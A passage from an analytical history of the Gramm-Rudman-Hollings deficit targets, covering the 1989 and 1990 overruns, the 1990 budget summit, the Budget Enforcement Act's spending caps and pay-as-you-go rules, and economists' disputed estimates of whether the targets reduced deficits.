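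| Drought relief and disaster aid | 2.2 |
| Lost interest savings and other items | 2.4 |

Catastrophic health insurance, a recent addition to Medicare, brought in more money in 1990 than it cost, so repealing it increased the deficit. The disaster aid followed Hurricane Hugo and an earthquake in California, which the negotiators could not have foreseen. But Congress had never instructed its committees to produce most of the asset sales and user fees.

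In fiscal 1989 the economic and technical errors canceled out, and legislation accounted for the whole $17 billion overrun. CBO found that the budget resolution for that year was the only one from 1980 to 1993 whose economic assumptions were not too optimistic.

### When the savings arrived

The Act's one-year test rewarded measures that saved money early. Auerbach checked whether this had changed the kinds of laws Congress passed. He used CBO's estimates of how new policies affected the deficit in the year they took effect and in each of the next five years. He compared these estimates for policies adopted before the 1985 Act, under its targets, and under the rules that replaced them in 1990.

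Before the Act, the average policy change increased the current year's deficit and reduced the deficits of the next five years. Under the targets, new policies reduced the current year's deficit considerably but had little effect on the deficit five years later. After 1990, the average change again increased the current year's deficit, and the savings came even later than before 1985. Auerbach left out the laws passed together with the 1985 Act and its replacement because they were hard to assign to a period.

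The pattern fits the incentives, but it depends on a few large laws. One was the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which immediately ended a tax credit for business investment and compensated companies partly through lower tax rates in later years. This contributed to the windfall of fiscal 1987. Few people considered the change a gimmick, and Congress had reasons for tax reform that had nothing to do with the deficit. Auerbach concludes that trying to separate good budget changes from bad ones is futile when the test covers a single year.

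Auerbach cites Reischauer's finding that half of the deficit reduction under the Act came from one-time savings, such as asset sales and moving agencies off the budget. Reischauer discusses the Act in *Taxes and Spending Under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings* (Reischauer 1990). In January 1990 CBO estimated that the laws of the previous six months would reduce the 1990 deficit by $12 billion but the 1991 deficit by only $5 billion.

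Congress had largely done what its own budget required that year. Blum calculates that the House committees produced $13.1 billion of the $13.5 billion in savings that the budget resolution required of them. But only a small portion of the measures saved money permanently. GAO's *Deficit Reductions for Fiscal Year 1990* (1989) criticized the Act for encouraging such short-term solutions, although it found that OMB and the President had substantially complied with the law.

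### Evasion and forecast error

Some of the methods were clearly deliberate. Officials chose to send the crop payments early and to borrow through an outside agency, and the budget negotiators knew their forecast was optimistic. Hollings complained that Congress was using his law "as a shield to hide behind". Robert Matsui, a California Democrat, blamed the law itself: "We set up targets we know we can't meet". Gramm answered that members of Congress should blame themselves.

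These choices explain only about $26 billion, or a little over a fifth, of the $120 billion by which the fiscal 1990 deficit exceeded the target. The optimistic assumptions account for about $20 billion, the difference between the negotiators' forecast and CBO's in April 1989. The asset sales and fees that never arrived account for about $6 billion. The shifted payments explain none of the overrun because they made the 1990 deficit smaller.

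The savings and loan costs are harder to classify. The negotiators knew that the government would have to rescue the thrifts, and their agreement ignored it. But Blum writes that the potential cost was unclear at the time and still very uncertain a year later. Counting all the unplanned rescue costs as evasion would raise the share to perhaps half, but that would be too harsh, because no one had a reliable estimate to include.

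CBO's record suggests that much of the error was honest. CBO did not have to meet a target, yet its October 1989 estimate was $79 billion too low. In March 1990, almost halfway through the fiscal year, its estimate of $159 billion was still $61 billion too low. Using CBO's October estimate instead of OMB's would have closed only about a quarter of the gap between the official figure and the actual deficit.

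The evidence against OMB is weaker still for fiscal 1989. That year's deficit included $9.1 billion for thrift rescues and $4 billion in payments moved from fiscal 1990. Without them, it would have been about $139 billion, below OMB's estimate of $145.5 billion. The comparison is rough because some of the rescue spending may have replaced costs that OMB had already counted.

Budget plans had also been too optimistic before the targets existed. In CBO's figures, the deficit exceeded the level in the budget resolution by an average of about $47 billion a year from 1980 to 1985, and by about the same amount from 1986 to 1990. The earlier years included a deep recession, so the similar averages do not show that the targets had no effect on forecasts.

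A better test is to compare two forecasts of the same budget, since both forecasters then face the same uncertainty about the economy. Auerbach cites evidence from Reischauer that the gap between OMB's projections and CBO's estimates of the same budgets widened after the 1985 Act. This suggests that the targets made official forecasts more optimistic. But Auerbach also found that CBO's own forecasts repeatedly underestimated deficits, and he thought it was hard to know how much of this came from political pressure.

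## 1990: the targets are abandoned

By October 1990 the deficit was too far above its target for favorable forecasts and one-time savings to close the gap. The target for fiscal 1991 was $64 billion, and any OMB estimate above $74 billion would trigger a sequester. OMB's final estimate was $147.3 billion, so the law required $83.3 billion in cuts. Lynch reports that the defense programs subject to the sequester would lose 34.7 percent and the other programs 31.6 percent. The largest cuts in any earlier order were 10.5 percent for defense and 8.5 percent for other programs, in November 1987, and Congress canceled them within five weeks.

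### How the gap grew

The table compares OMB's estimate with the one in CBO's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990), issued on October 10. The last row adds the $70 billion or more that CBO expected the government to need for failed savings and loan associations, and applies the Act's formula to the total. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Estimate for fiscal 1991 | Deficit | Excess over target | Defense cut | Other cut |
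|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | 147.3 | 83.3 | 34.7% | 31.6% |
| CBO | 163.4 | 99.4 | 41.1% | 37.3% |
| CBO, with the full savings and loan rescue | about 233 | about 169 | about 70% | about 65% |

Most of the official gap came from earlier misses. The fiscal 1989 deficit was $16 billion over its target, and the target then fell by $36 billion in each of the next two years. Early in 1990, CBO forecast a deficit of $138 billion for fiscal 1990 and expected no further decline under current policy, although the law required a balanced budget by 1993. Even if this forecast had been right, the fiscal 1991 deficit would have been about $74 billion over the target.

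Bush claimed that his budget for fiscal 1991 would meet the target. In April, Reischauer told a House subcommittee that Bush's proposals would leave a deficit of $131 billion. The administration's more optimistic assumptions accounted for $26 billion of the difference, and its omission of the Resolution Trust Corporation's working capital accounted for much of the rest. CBO expected the corporation to add nearly $30 billion to the 1991 deficit, about as much as all of Bush's proposals would save.

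The economy then weakened. Iraq invaded Kuwait in early August, and oil prices rose sharply. Between July and October, CBO lowered its forecast of 1991 economic growth from 2.5 percent to 0.6 percent, and the new economic forecast added $41 billion to the projected deficit for that fiscal year, according to CBO's *The 1990 Budget Agreement* (1990). The October sequester estimates did not include this increase because the law required CBO and OMB to keep their summer assumptions.

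Congress could not yet use the Act's fast procedure for suspending the targets in a slump. CBO's *Initial Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) put growth at annual rates of 1.7 percent and 1.2 percent in the first two quarters of 1990, just above the 1 percent threshold. In August, CBO saw a greater risk of recession but did not forecast one.

The exemptions made the percentage cuts much larger. The required $83.3 billion was only about 6.5 percent of the outlays CBO projected for the year, but the uniform cuts could apply to less than a fifth of those outlays, about $121 billion in defense and the same amount elsewhere. Bush had exempted military personnel, which removed $77 billion from the defense base. CBO calculated in August that this exemption raised the defense cut under its own estimate from 25 percent to 41.8 percent.

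### A threat too large to believe

Reischauer (1992) told the House Budget Committee that the required sequester "ultimately became so large that it ceased to be credible". He thought members of Congress and officials would find a 10 percent cut more believable than a 50 percent one.

Suppose a committee chairman is certain that a 10 percent cut to his programs will take effect if the talks fail. His expected loss is 10 percent. If the threatened cut is 35 percent but he sees only one chance in ten that Congress will allow it, his expected loss is 3.5 percent, so the larger threat gives him less reason to accept a deal he dislikes.

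Under fixed targets, any miss that carries over into the next year adds to that year's required cut. The threatened cut therefore grows when Congress fails to act, and past some point a larger cut is a weaker threat. To address this, Reischauer proposed spreading the cuts over more of the budget, which would reduce each program's share and give the defenders of exempt programs a reason to negotiate.

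In April 1990, Daniel Mitchell of the Heritage Foundation argued in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* for keeping the sequester and letting it take effect if necessary, because the automatic cuts guaranteed a smaller deficit when Congress would not produce one itself. He blamed Congress for the postponed targets and saw the delay as a reason to keep the trigger. If members thought the formula unfair, he argued, they could apply it to more programs. He also saw a benefit in forcing Congress to pay for new programs. When Congress taxed the elderly to pay for catastrophic health insurance, they revolted and it repealed the program. To Mitchell, this showed that people want less from government when they have to pay for it.

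Mitchell proposed a second sequester in the middle of the fiscal year to cover spending that Congress added after October. He also supported an administration proposal to require more than a simple majority in each chamber to cancel a sequester. This would have made the threat of a sequester more believable by making it harder to withdraw. But Congress could have repealed the requirement by passing another law, much as it had rewritten the targets in 1987.

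Mitchell also relied on an official forecast of $123.8 billion for the fiscal 1990 deficit, which turned out to be almost $97 billion too low. His case was stronger for the moderate cuts this forecast implied than for the cuts Congress faced in October.

Some Democrats wanted to abolish the sequester. Rostenkowski, who had defended the trigger in 1987, now proposed repealing it and raising taxes by $29 billion in the first year, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Rostenkowski's Budget Proposal*.

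### The Panetta and Russo bills

Two House Democrats, Panetta and Marty Russo of Illinois, proposed replacing the deficit targets with targets for savings. For example, a law could require Congress to cut the deficit by $36 billion from its projected level, rather than to reach a deficit of $64 billion. Congress had already used a temporary version of this approach in the 1987 Act, which required $23 billion of savings for fiscal 1988.

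Reischauer compared the two bills in his April testimony. The main differences concerned enforcement.

| | Panetta bill (H.R. 3929) | Russo bill (H.R. 4164) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual requirement | Savings, set by a flexible rule | Savings, set as dollar amounts |
| Enforcement | Stronger points of order, with no sequester | Sequester with a revised formula |
| Pay-as-you-go | Used to set the annual savings targets | Applied to new budget initiatives |
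| Savings and loan rescue | No specific exclusion | Asset sales could not lower the deficit, but rescue spending could raise it |

Both bills would have removed Social Security from the calculation, looked more than one year ahead, and stopped Congress from meeting its targets by moving payments between years. The Panetta bill would also have changed the accounting for government loans to reflect their real cost.

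Reischauer saw two advantages in requiring savings. First, a mistaken forecast in one year would no longer make all the later targets unrealistic. Second, Congress and the President would gain less from an optimistic forecast. Assuming $20 billion more in tax receipts removes the need for $20 billion in savings under a deficit target, but under a savings target Congress still has to find the same savings.

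However, savings targets would give politicians more reason to manipulate the baseline. If a baseline assumes that a program will grow by $10 billion and Congress lets it grow by $6 billion, Congress can claim a $4 billion saving. Raising the assumed growth to $12 billion would increase the claimed saving to $6 billion without any change in spending. Reischauer warned of such "budgetary games".

He also doubted that points of order would be as credible as a sequester. He thought either bill could work, but he was "extremely skeptical" that new procedures were the main thing missing. Like Gilmour, he mainly blamed political disagreement for the deficits.

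### The budget summit

Administration officials and congressional leaders began negotiating in May and finished at Andrews Air Force Base. On September 30 they announced a plan to cut deficits by $500 billion over five years. It included higher taxes, although Bush had promised "no new taxes" in his 1988 campaign.

The House rejected the plan. Reason's *Washington* (1991) reports that rank-and-file Republicans, business groups and taxpayer organizations objected to it, and that some critics pointed out that deficits had risen after earlier summits that raised taxes. Democrats had a majority in the House, so the plan could not have failed unless some of them also opposed it.

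The negotiators revised the plan, and the House approved a new budget resolution on October 8 and the Senate the next day. The resolution required committees to raise revenue and cut direct spending by a combined $246 billion over five years. On October 15, Bush issued the sequester order that Gramm-Rudman-Hollings required. Congress passed the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 on the weekend of October 27 and 28, and Bush signed it on November 5. The law canceled the sequester order, and one part of it, the Budget Enforcement Act (the 1990 Act), replaced the fixed deficit targets.

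CBO estimated that the whole agreement would save $496 billion, compared with its July projections. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars and do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of savings | 1991 | 1995 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher revenue | 18 | 39 | 158 |
| Lower direct spending and higher fees | 11 | 20 | 80 |
| Appropriations already passed | 6 | 13 | 48 |
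| Further cuts needed to meet the spending caps | 0 | 64 | 149 |
| Lower interest costs | 1 | 27 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 163 | 496 |

Most of the new revenue came from a few tax increases. Congress raised income taxes on high earners by $40 billion, partly through a 31 percent tax rate, and raised taxes on telephone service, tobacco, alcohol, luxury goods and air travel by $41 billion. It also added five cents a gallon to fuel taxes and applied the Medicare tax to more of high earners' wages. Medicare would save $43 billion, mostly by paying doctors and hospitals less. The appropriations Congress had passed cut defense by $91 billion over the five years but added $43 billion to other programs.

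The opponents, who included a majority of Republicans in each chamber, argued that the deal had replaced real cuts with tax increases, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Results Are in on the 1990 Budget Agreement*. Their complaint had some basis for fiscal 1991, when the agreement would save $35 billion, less than half of what the sequester would have cut. But the agreement's savings grew every year, whereas the measures Congress had used to meet the old targets often saved money only once. About a third of the total savings depended on later Congresses keeping appropriations under the new caps.

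Lynch says the leaders reached the agreement with the sequester looming, which suggests the threat still had some force. Reischauer could reply that the leaders had reason to want a deal even if nobody believed the 35 percent cuts would happen, because they also had to change the law that required them. The events support both views. The deadline helped produce the largest agreement made under the Act, and Congress used that agreement to end the fixed targets.

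### Spending caps

The old law tried to force Congress and the President to agree on new savings. Lynch explains that the 1990 Act was meant to preserve savings they had already agreed on. Reischauer thought budget procedures could do well at preserving agreed savings.

The 1990 Act capped both budget authority and outlays for discretionary spending. From 1991 to 1993, defense, international programs and domestic programs each had their own caps, so Congress could not cut defense to pay for domestic programs. In 1994 and 1995 a single cap covered all three. The table gives the original limits on new budget authority in billions of dollars. They come from the negotiators' explanation of the law, reprinted in *Emergency Powers to Eliminate Deficits in Excess of Maximum Deficit Amount*, an annotated text of the amended statute.

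| Category | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 288.9 | 291.6 | 291.8 | – | – |
| International | 20.1 | 20.5 | 21.4 | – | – |
| Domestic | 182.7 | 191.3 | 198.3 | – | – |
| Total | 491.7 | 503.4 | 511.5 | 510.8 | 517.7 |

CBO noted that these limits would not let appropriations grow as fast as inflation. The President had to adjust the limits each year for some changes, including differences between actual and expected inflation, new accounting definitions, and extra money for tax enforcement.

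The *Budget Enforcement Act of 1990* defines a breach as the amount by which new budget authority or outlays in a category exceed the category's limit. Members could first object to an appropriations bill by raising a point of order, which the Senate needed 60 votes to waive. If Congress passed the bill anyway, the President had to cut all nonexempt programs in that category by a uniform percentage within 15 days after the session ended, leaving other categories uncut.

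Unlike the old law, the new one also had rules for money that Congress added later in the fiscal year. If an extra appropriation became law before July 1 and breached a cap, a sequester followed 15 days later. If it became law in the last three months of the fiscal year, the following year's cap fell by the amount of the breach.

Congress breached a cap almost immediately. CBO's revised *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 1991* (1990) explains that, because of a drafting error, the fiscal 1991 foreign aid bill put the international category $395 million over its limit. Bush ordered a 1.9 percent cut in international programs on November 9, four days after signing the law. CBO said the new procedures had "already shown their effectiveness", although a small accidental breach was not much of a test of them.

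OMB's estimates still determined whether a sequester took place, while Congress generally relied on CBO's when it wrote bills. To keep a disagreement between them from causing an accidental sequester, the law allowed outlays to exceed a cap slightly if budget authority stayed within its own limit. In the first year, OMB estimated that domestic outlays were $1.58 billion over their cap, CBO estimated that they were $469 million under, and the allowance prevented a sequester. In January 1991, OMB's acting general counsel concluded that the President could also use the allowance when asking Congress for extra money. Like the old $10 billion margin, the allowance could therefore become room for more spending.

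### Pay-as-you-go

The 1990 Act applied a pay-as-you-go (PAYGO) rule to taxes and direct spending. New laws, taken together, could not increase the deficit in any year from 1992 to 1995. Congress could cut taxes or expand a benefit if it raised other taxes or reduced other direct spending by the same amount.

When a tax or direct spending bill became law, OMB estimated how much it would change the deficit in each year through 1995 and recorded the estimates on a running scorecard. At the end of each session of Congress, OMB added up the effects on the current fiscal year and the year before. If the total was a net increase in the deficit, the President had to order a sequester large enough to offset it.

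For example, suppose one law cuts taxes by $6 billion in fiscal 1993 and another saves $4 billion that year by raising Medicare premiums. If the scorecard has no other entries, the balance is a $2 billion increase in the deficit, and a sequester has to save $2 billion. If more illness also makes existing Medicare benefits cost $10 billion more than expected, OMB adds nothing to the scorecard, because no new law caused that increase.

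A PAYGO sequester could cut only direct spending, even when a tax cut had caused the deficit increase. The House had wanted to take half of any excess above $5 billion from discretionary programs, but the final law spared those programs. It also exempted Social Security, low-income, regular unemployment and most veterans' benefits, and limited Medicare cuts to 4 percent. Spending to meet the government's existing deposit insurance commitments did not count on the scorecard, so Congress could continue the savings and loan rescue without offsetting its cost.

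The separate sequesters made each group of lawmakers responsible for its own decisions. If the tax committees passed an unfunded tax cut, an appropriations committee that had stayed under its caps would not lose money. Lawmakers could not use savings under the caps to pay for a tax cut or a new benefit. Reischauer said the law punished people for the consequences of their own actions "but not for the sins of others".

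The caps and PAYGO both had an exemption for emergencies. If the President designated a provision as an emergency requirement and Congress did the same in the law, its cost did not count against either. The government immediately used the exemption for Operation Desert Shield, its military deployment after the invasion of Kuwait. Requiring both branches to agree gave some protection against abuse, but not when both wanted the money.

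The House still distrusted OMB's control of the estimates. In January 1991 it adopted a rule requiring every tax or direct spending bill to declare that CBO's cost estimate would be the official one. The House mostly ignored the rule and repealed it two years later. Gephardt, by then the majority leader, said it had "proved to be difficult to implement".

### Deficit targets in name only

The 1990 Act still listed deficit targets through 1995, but they were much higher and excluded Social Security. The last column of the table gives a rough comparison with the old targets by subtracting the combined surpluses that CBO projected for Social Security and the Postal Service. The figures are in billions of dollars.

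| Fiscal year | Old target | New target, without Social Security | New target on roughly the old basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 64 | 327 | 260 |
| 1992 | 28 | 317 | 242 |
| 1993 | 0 | 236 | 154 |
| 1994 | – | 102 | 3 |
| 1995 | – | 83 | surplus of 31 |

On paper, Congress again promised a nearly balanced budget, this time in 1994. According to the annotated statute, fixed targets had always promised balance "in an unreachable future". The savings and loan rescue accounted for much of the target's sharp drop in 1994. CBO expected deposit insurance to cost $28 billion in 1993 and bring in $44 billion in 1994, probably in large part from selling the assets of failed thrifts. That $72 billion swing is more than half of the fall in the target between the two years.

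The new figures mattered little because they moved with the forecast. The President had to recalculate the targets using current economic and technical assumptions when he submitted the budgets for 1992 and 1993, and he could choose whether to do so for 1994 and 1995. Each new target was the deficit expected under the new forecast, assuming that appropriations met the caps and excluding the effect of tax and direct spending laws passed since 1990.

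The deficit could therefore exceed an adjusted target only if Congress broke the caps or PAYGO, and those rules had their own sequesters. CBO told Congress that no sequester would be needed to meet the deficit targets in 1992 and 1993 if Congress followed the caps and PAYGO. The same would hold in 1994 and 1995 if the President chose to adjust the targets. If he did not, the old kind of sequester would return, with a margin of $15 billion.

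By December 1990, CBO already expected the targets to change. It projected a 1992 deficit, excluding Social Security, of $337 billion, or $20 billion above the target Congress had set a few weeks earlier. This would have been the start of another gap between the deficit and the target under the old law, but the new law had the President raise the target in his next budget.

### One shock under different rules

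An invented example shows how differently the rules respond to a recession. Suppose the deficit is $100 billion and would stay there if Congress did nothing. The old schedule limits the deficit to $100 billion this year and $64 billion next year. After this year's snapshot, a recession adds $80 billion to the deficit in each year. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what each kind of rule requires for the second year, ignoring margins and any savings Congress has already enacted.

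| Rule | Savings required without the shock | Savings required with the shock | Second-year deficit after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deficit target | 36 | 116 | 64 |
| Required savings of 36 a year | 36 | 36 | 144 |
| 1990 Act | 0 | 0 | 180 |

A fixed target requires Congress to make up all $80 billion in one year, on top of the $36 billion it already had to save. A rule like those in the Panetta and Russo bills keeps the same pace of deficit reduction and balances the budget later. The 1990 Act requires no additional savings, so the deficit stays $80 billion higher until the economy recovers or Congress chooses to act.

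The result changes if Congress causes the increase itself, for example by passing an $80 billion tax cut after the snapshot. The old law would impose no penalty in the first year but would require $116 billion of savings in the second. The 1990 Act would require an $80 billion sequester at the end of the session, or as much of that as the eligible programs could supply. The 1990 Act was therefore stricter on new legislation than the old law, and it took effect sooner.

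### Forecast errors under the new rules

The cost of this approach is that nobody has to correct a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Auerbach expressed the problem as an equation. Under the old rule, if Congress just complied, the deficit missed its target by one year's economic and technical errors. Under the new rule, there is no independent target. CBO first forecasts a year's deficit about six years before that year ends, and new laws may not increase it. Let *F*₀ be that first forecast, and let *E* and *T* be the economic and technical errors that appear in each of the following six years. If new laws leave the deficit unchanged, the actual deficit *D* is

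*D* = *F*₀ + (*E*₁ + *T*₁) + (*E*₂ + *T*₂) + … + (*E*₆ + *T*₆)

The errors add up because no later step removes them. Even if they were as likely to be favorable as unfavorable, six years of independent errors of similar size would typically total about 2.4 times a single year's error. In practice, they had mostly gone in one direction. Auerbach calculated that from 1983 to 1993, official forecasts overestimated a typical year's revenue by a total of $123.8 billion over the six years.

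Auerbach also objected to using CBO's first forecast for a year as the baseline for that year's deficit. The forecast was not necessarily a sensible level for the deficit, and Congress could raise it by moving costs to years that CBO had not yet forecast. Suppose the forecasts run through 1999 and Congress moves some tax payments from 2000 to 1999. The extra revenue can pay for a new program in 1999. CBO's first forecast for 2000 then shows a larger deficit because of the missing taxes, and that larger deficit becomes the baseline. Under a fixed target for 2000, Congress would have had to replace the lost revenue.

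This criticism is correct about the design of the 1990 Act, but it makes the old rule look better than it was. The old equation contains only one year of errors because it assumes that Congress makes up for all earlier ones when it meets the next target. When Congress faced large accumulated gaps in 1987 and 1990, it changed the law instead of closing them, so past errors persisted under the fixed targets too. The main difference was that the 1990 Act no longer required Congress to correct them.

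In 1992, Reischauer advised Congress against bringing back fixed deficit targets. He recommended extending the caps and PAYGO beyond 1995 so that Congress could not postpone costs until the rules expired. He also suggested requiring a set amount of additional savings each year, such as $40 billion, until the deficit reached a chosen level. If Congress fell short, an automatic income tax surcharge and a sequester covering much more of the budget could make up the difference. The annual requirement would correct forecast errors gradually, and the surcharge and sequester would threaten both opponents of higher taxes and defenders of spending.

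## Whether the targets reduced deficits

The deficit exceeded its target in every year that the fixed targets were in force, but the targets may still have led Congress to borrow less than it otherwise would have. Any such effect is much harder to estimate than the size of the misses, and the economists who have tried do not agree.

### Targets and outcomes

The table's figures, in billions of dollars, come from the Congressional Research Service and Poterba and colleagues. The official estimate is the last one before the final decision on a sequester. The last column gives the expected first-year savings from the automatic cuts that Congress left in force.

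| Fiscal year | 1985 Act target | 1987 Act target | Official estimate | Actual deficit | Excess over target in force | Cuts left in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 220.5 | 221.2 | 49.3 | 11.7 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 151 | 149.7 | 5.7 | – |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 164.0 | 155.1 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 145.5 | 152.0 | 16.0 | – |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 116.1 | 220.4 | 120.4 | about 5 |

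The deficit exceeded the targets in force by an average of about $40 billion a year, and the original targets by about $73 billion. It came within $10 billion of its target only in 1987.

The misses were larger in the three years with a sequester, averaging about $60 billion, than in the two years without one. A sequester took place only when the official estimate was already well above the target, so the larger misses do not mean that sequesters made deficits worse.

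The automatic cuts that Congress left in force saved only about $17 billion, less than 2 percent of the five years' combined deficits. If the Act had a large effect, it must have come from laws that Congress passed to avoid a sequester, or from tax cuts and new spending that the Act deterred.

### Social Security, defense and the economy

The deficit fell for a while, from 5.3 percent of GNP in 1986 to 2.9 percent in 1989, as Reischauer noted in his April 1990 testimony. But he named two causes that predated the Act. Congress had legislated growing Social Security surpluses in 1983, and Congress and the public had already turned against large increases in defense spending.

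The 1983 law brought forward increases in the payroll tax, taxed some of the benefits of better-off retirees and delayed a benefit increase by six months. As a result, Social Security took in more than it paid out, and the surplus reduced the total deficit. The table, from Poterba and colleagues, shows the surplus and the deficit separately, in billions of dollars.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
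|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit without Social Security | 238 | 169 | 194 | 205 | 277 |
| Social Security surplus | 17 | 20 | 39 | 52 | 57 |
| Total deficit | 221 | 150 | 155 | 152 | 220 |

Between 1986 and 1989 the surplus grew by $35 billion, about half of the $69 billion fall in the total deficit. As a share of GNP, however, the surplus grew by about 0.6 percentage points, only a quarter of the 2.4-point fall in the deficit.

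The timing is harder to reconcile with a strong effect of the targets. Outside Social Security, the whole improvement came in 1987, the year of the tax reform windfall and the large asset sales, when the deficit fell from about 5.7 percent of GNP to 3.8 percent. It then rose every year in dollars, although the targets were supposed to become stricter. As a share of GNP, it stayed near 4 percent for two years and reached about 5.1 percent in 1990.

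The economy also helped. The deficit fell from 4.9 percent of GNP in calendar 1986 to 2.6 percent in 1989. On the same accounting basis, Poterba and colleagues' estimate of the deficit at a constant unemployment rate fell only from 4.3 percent to 3.7 percent. Economic growth therefore explains roughly three-quarters of the decline. The remaining 0.6 points are about equal to the growth of the Social Security surplus, so the rest of the budget hardly improved. This last comparison is rough because the deficit and Social Security figures use different years and accounting rules.

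Holding the deficit in the rest of the budget steady could still have been an achievement if it would otherwise have grown. Judging that requires a forecast of the deficit under the old policies.

### Outcomes compared with the 1985 forecasts

Miller, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, made this comparison in *Gramm-Rudman-Hollings' Hold on Budget Policy* (1989), starting from two projections that CBO published in August 1985. One assumed that existing policies would continue. The other assumed that Congress would carry out the budget resolution it had just adopted, and extended the resolution's policies to 1990. The table adds the actual deficits, including those for 1989 and 1990, which Miller did not yet have. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

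| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policies (baseline) | 212 | 229 | 243 | 264 | 285 |
| Policies of the 1985 budget resolution | 175 | 163 | 143 | 132 | 120 |
| Actual deficit | 221 | 150 | 155 | 152 | 220 |
| Actual deficit minus baseline | +9 | −79 | −88 | −112 | −65 |

From 1986 to 1988 the actual deficit averaged only $15 billion more than the projection based on the resolution. Economic conditions were also close to CBO's forecast. Growth averaged 3.2 percent a year instead of the forecast 3.4, and three-month Treasury bills yielded 6.2 percent instead of 7.3. Using CBO's rules of thumb, Miller calculated that these differences changed the deficit by no more than $8 billion in any year. He concluded that policy had stayed close to the 1985 plan, and that the Act was the reason. Congress had done little to carry out the resolution until the Act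 passed in December.

Miller also rejected the argument that growing Social Security surpluses explained why the actual deficit was lower than CBO's baseline. CBO had already counted those surpluses in the baseline, which still showed the deficit rising to $285 billion.

He was right about this, but it does not contradict Reischauer. The surpluses help explain why the deficit was lower in 1989 than in 1986, but not why it was lower than CBO had projected. Miller's comparison is better for judging the Act, because the 1983 law would have produced the surpluses even without deficit targets.

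Miller's evidence that policy followed the plan is weaker. The $15 billion average combines errors of $46 billion, −$13 billion and $12 billion, which partly cancel out, and the average ignoring sign is about $24 billion. Miller also treated every error not caused by the economy as a difference in policy. The close match in 1987 owed much to one-time savings rather than the lasting spending cuts the resolution had called for.

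A larger problem is that Congress adopted the resolution four months before it passed the Act. The resolution was supposed to save $164 billion in 1990, including $74 billion from defense and $33 billion from lower interest costs. The baseline assumed that the defense buildup would continue, but Congress had already decided to stop it. Some of the gap between the baseline and the actual deficit would probably have appeared without the Act.

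How much the targets reduced deficits depends on whether Congress would have kept to its plan without them. Reischauer mentioned the view that the Act had turned "a mere sentiment toward defense restraint" into actual cuts. In CBO's figures, however, deficits exceeded the levels in budget resolutions by about as much after 1985 as before, so there is no clear sign that resolutions became more binding under the Act.

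### Spending growth before and after the Act

Mitchell, writing for the Heritage Foundation, made the most favorable case for the law by pointing to slower growth in federal spending. He reported that spending grew by 9.9 percent a year between 1980 and 1985 and by 4.8 percent a year afterward, or 4.0 percent and 1.4 percent after inflation. If spending had kept growing at the old rate, he wrote, the 1990 deficit would have been more than $300 billion higher.

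Two months earlier, the Heritage Foundation's *What the States Can Teach Congress About Balancing the Budget* (1990) had given different rates, 8.7 percent before the Act and 3.2 percent after it. The official totals support Mitchell's figures for the years up to 1989, but his 1990 figure was an estimate, and actual outlays were $55 billion higher. With that correction, growth still slowed, but by less than he thought, to about 5.8 percent a year after 1985, or roughly 2.3 percent after inflation.

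The early 1980s are also a poor guide to what would have happened after 1985 without the Act. Between 1980 and 1985, defense and interest together grew by 2.7 percent of GNP, more than total federal outlays did. Between 1985 and 1989, interest stayed at 3.3 percent of GNP and defense fell from 6.4 percent to 5.9 percent. Most of the slowdown in spending growth therefore came from two items that were unlikely to keep growing so fast. The Act may have helped end the defense buildup, but it did not control interest rates.

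Mitchell also compared the deficit with CBO's projections from early 1985. The actual deficit in 1989 was $120 billion below the projection. He expected the difference to reach $172 billion in 1990, but it was $76 billion. The Act gets credit in this comparison, as in Miller's, for everything that changed after the forecast, including defense decisions that Congress made before the Act passed.

### Exempt and nonexempt programs

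Comparing programs avoids part of this problem. If the threat of a sequester restrained spending, the restraint should have been concentrated in programs that a sequester could cut, whereas a Congress that had simply become more worried about deficits might have restrained spending of all kinds.

In *The influence of the gramm-rudman-hollings act on federal budgetary outcomes, 1986-1989*, Hahm, Kamlet and colleagues (1992) treated budgeting as a negotiation in which only the defenders of nonexempt programs had a reason to reach an agreement. They estimated that the Act had restrained spending by $59 billion by fiscal 1989, equal to about 5 percent of that year's outlays. The restraint fell on nonexempt programs, while exempt programs, if anything, grew faster than they would have without the Act.

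The result fits the objection that exemptions weakened the threat of a sequester, but the same pattern could have appeared without one. Congress exempted Social Security and the main programs for poor people because they had strong support or because cuts would cause hardship, and it would probably have protected many of them in ordinary budget negotiations too.

The estimate also depends on what Hahm and colleagues assumed would have happened without the Act. They projected taxes and spending from the previous 23 years, when deficits were generally rising, according to *Fiscal Rules, What Does the American Experience Tell Us?* (2012) by Lutz and Follette, economists at the Federal Reserve Board. Lutz and Follette argue that the policies of those years could not have continued. Congress had already passed deficit-reduction laws in 1982 and 1984, so attitudes toward deficits may have changed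 before the Act. If so, the $59 billion includes savings that Congress would have made anyway.

The studies also disagree about timing. Hahm and colleagues found that the Act restrained spending more effectively after the 1987 changes, which would fit if restoring the automatic trigger had strengthened the threat of cuts. But Lutz and Follette found that nondefense discretionary spending fell sharply relative to the economy in 1986 and 1987, then grew as fast as the economy's capacity for the next three years. The later restraint was mostly in defense, where relations with other countries may have mattered more than the budget law.

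### Changes in tax and spending laws

Lutz and Follette looked for a change in the laws Congress passed. Apart from the 1981 tax cut, the tax bills after 1985 were smaller than those earlier in the decade. Cuts to benefit programs continued but were no deeper than before. For example, Lutz and Follette put the Medicare hospital cuts of 1982 and 1984 at 0.5 and 0.3 percent of taxable payroll. Congress made further cuts worth 0.4 percent in 1987, then added 0.8 percent in 1988 and 1989. Lutz and Follette conclude there is "little clear evidence" that the Act produced additional deficit reduction. They wrongly date the first sequester to 1989, but their argument does not depend on that date.

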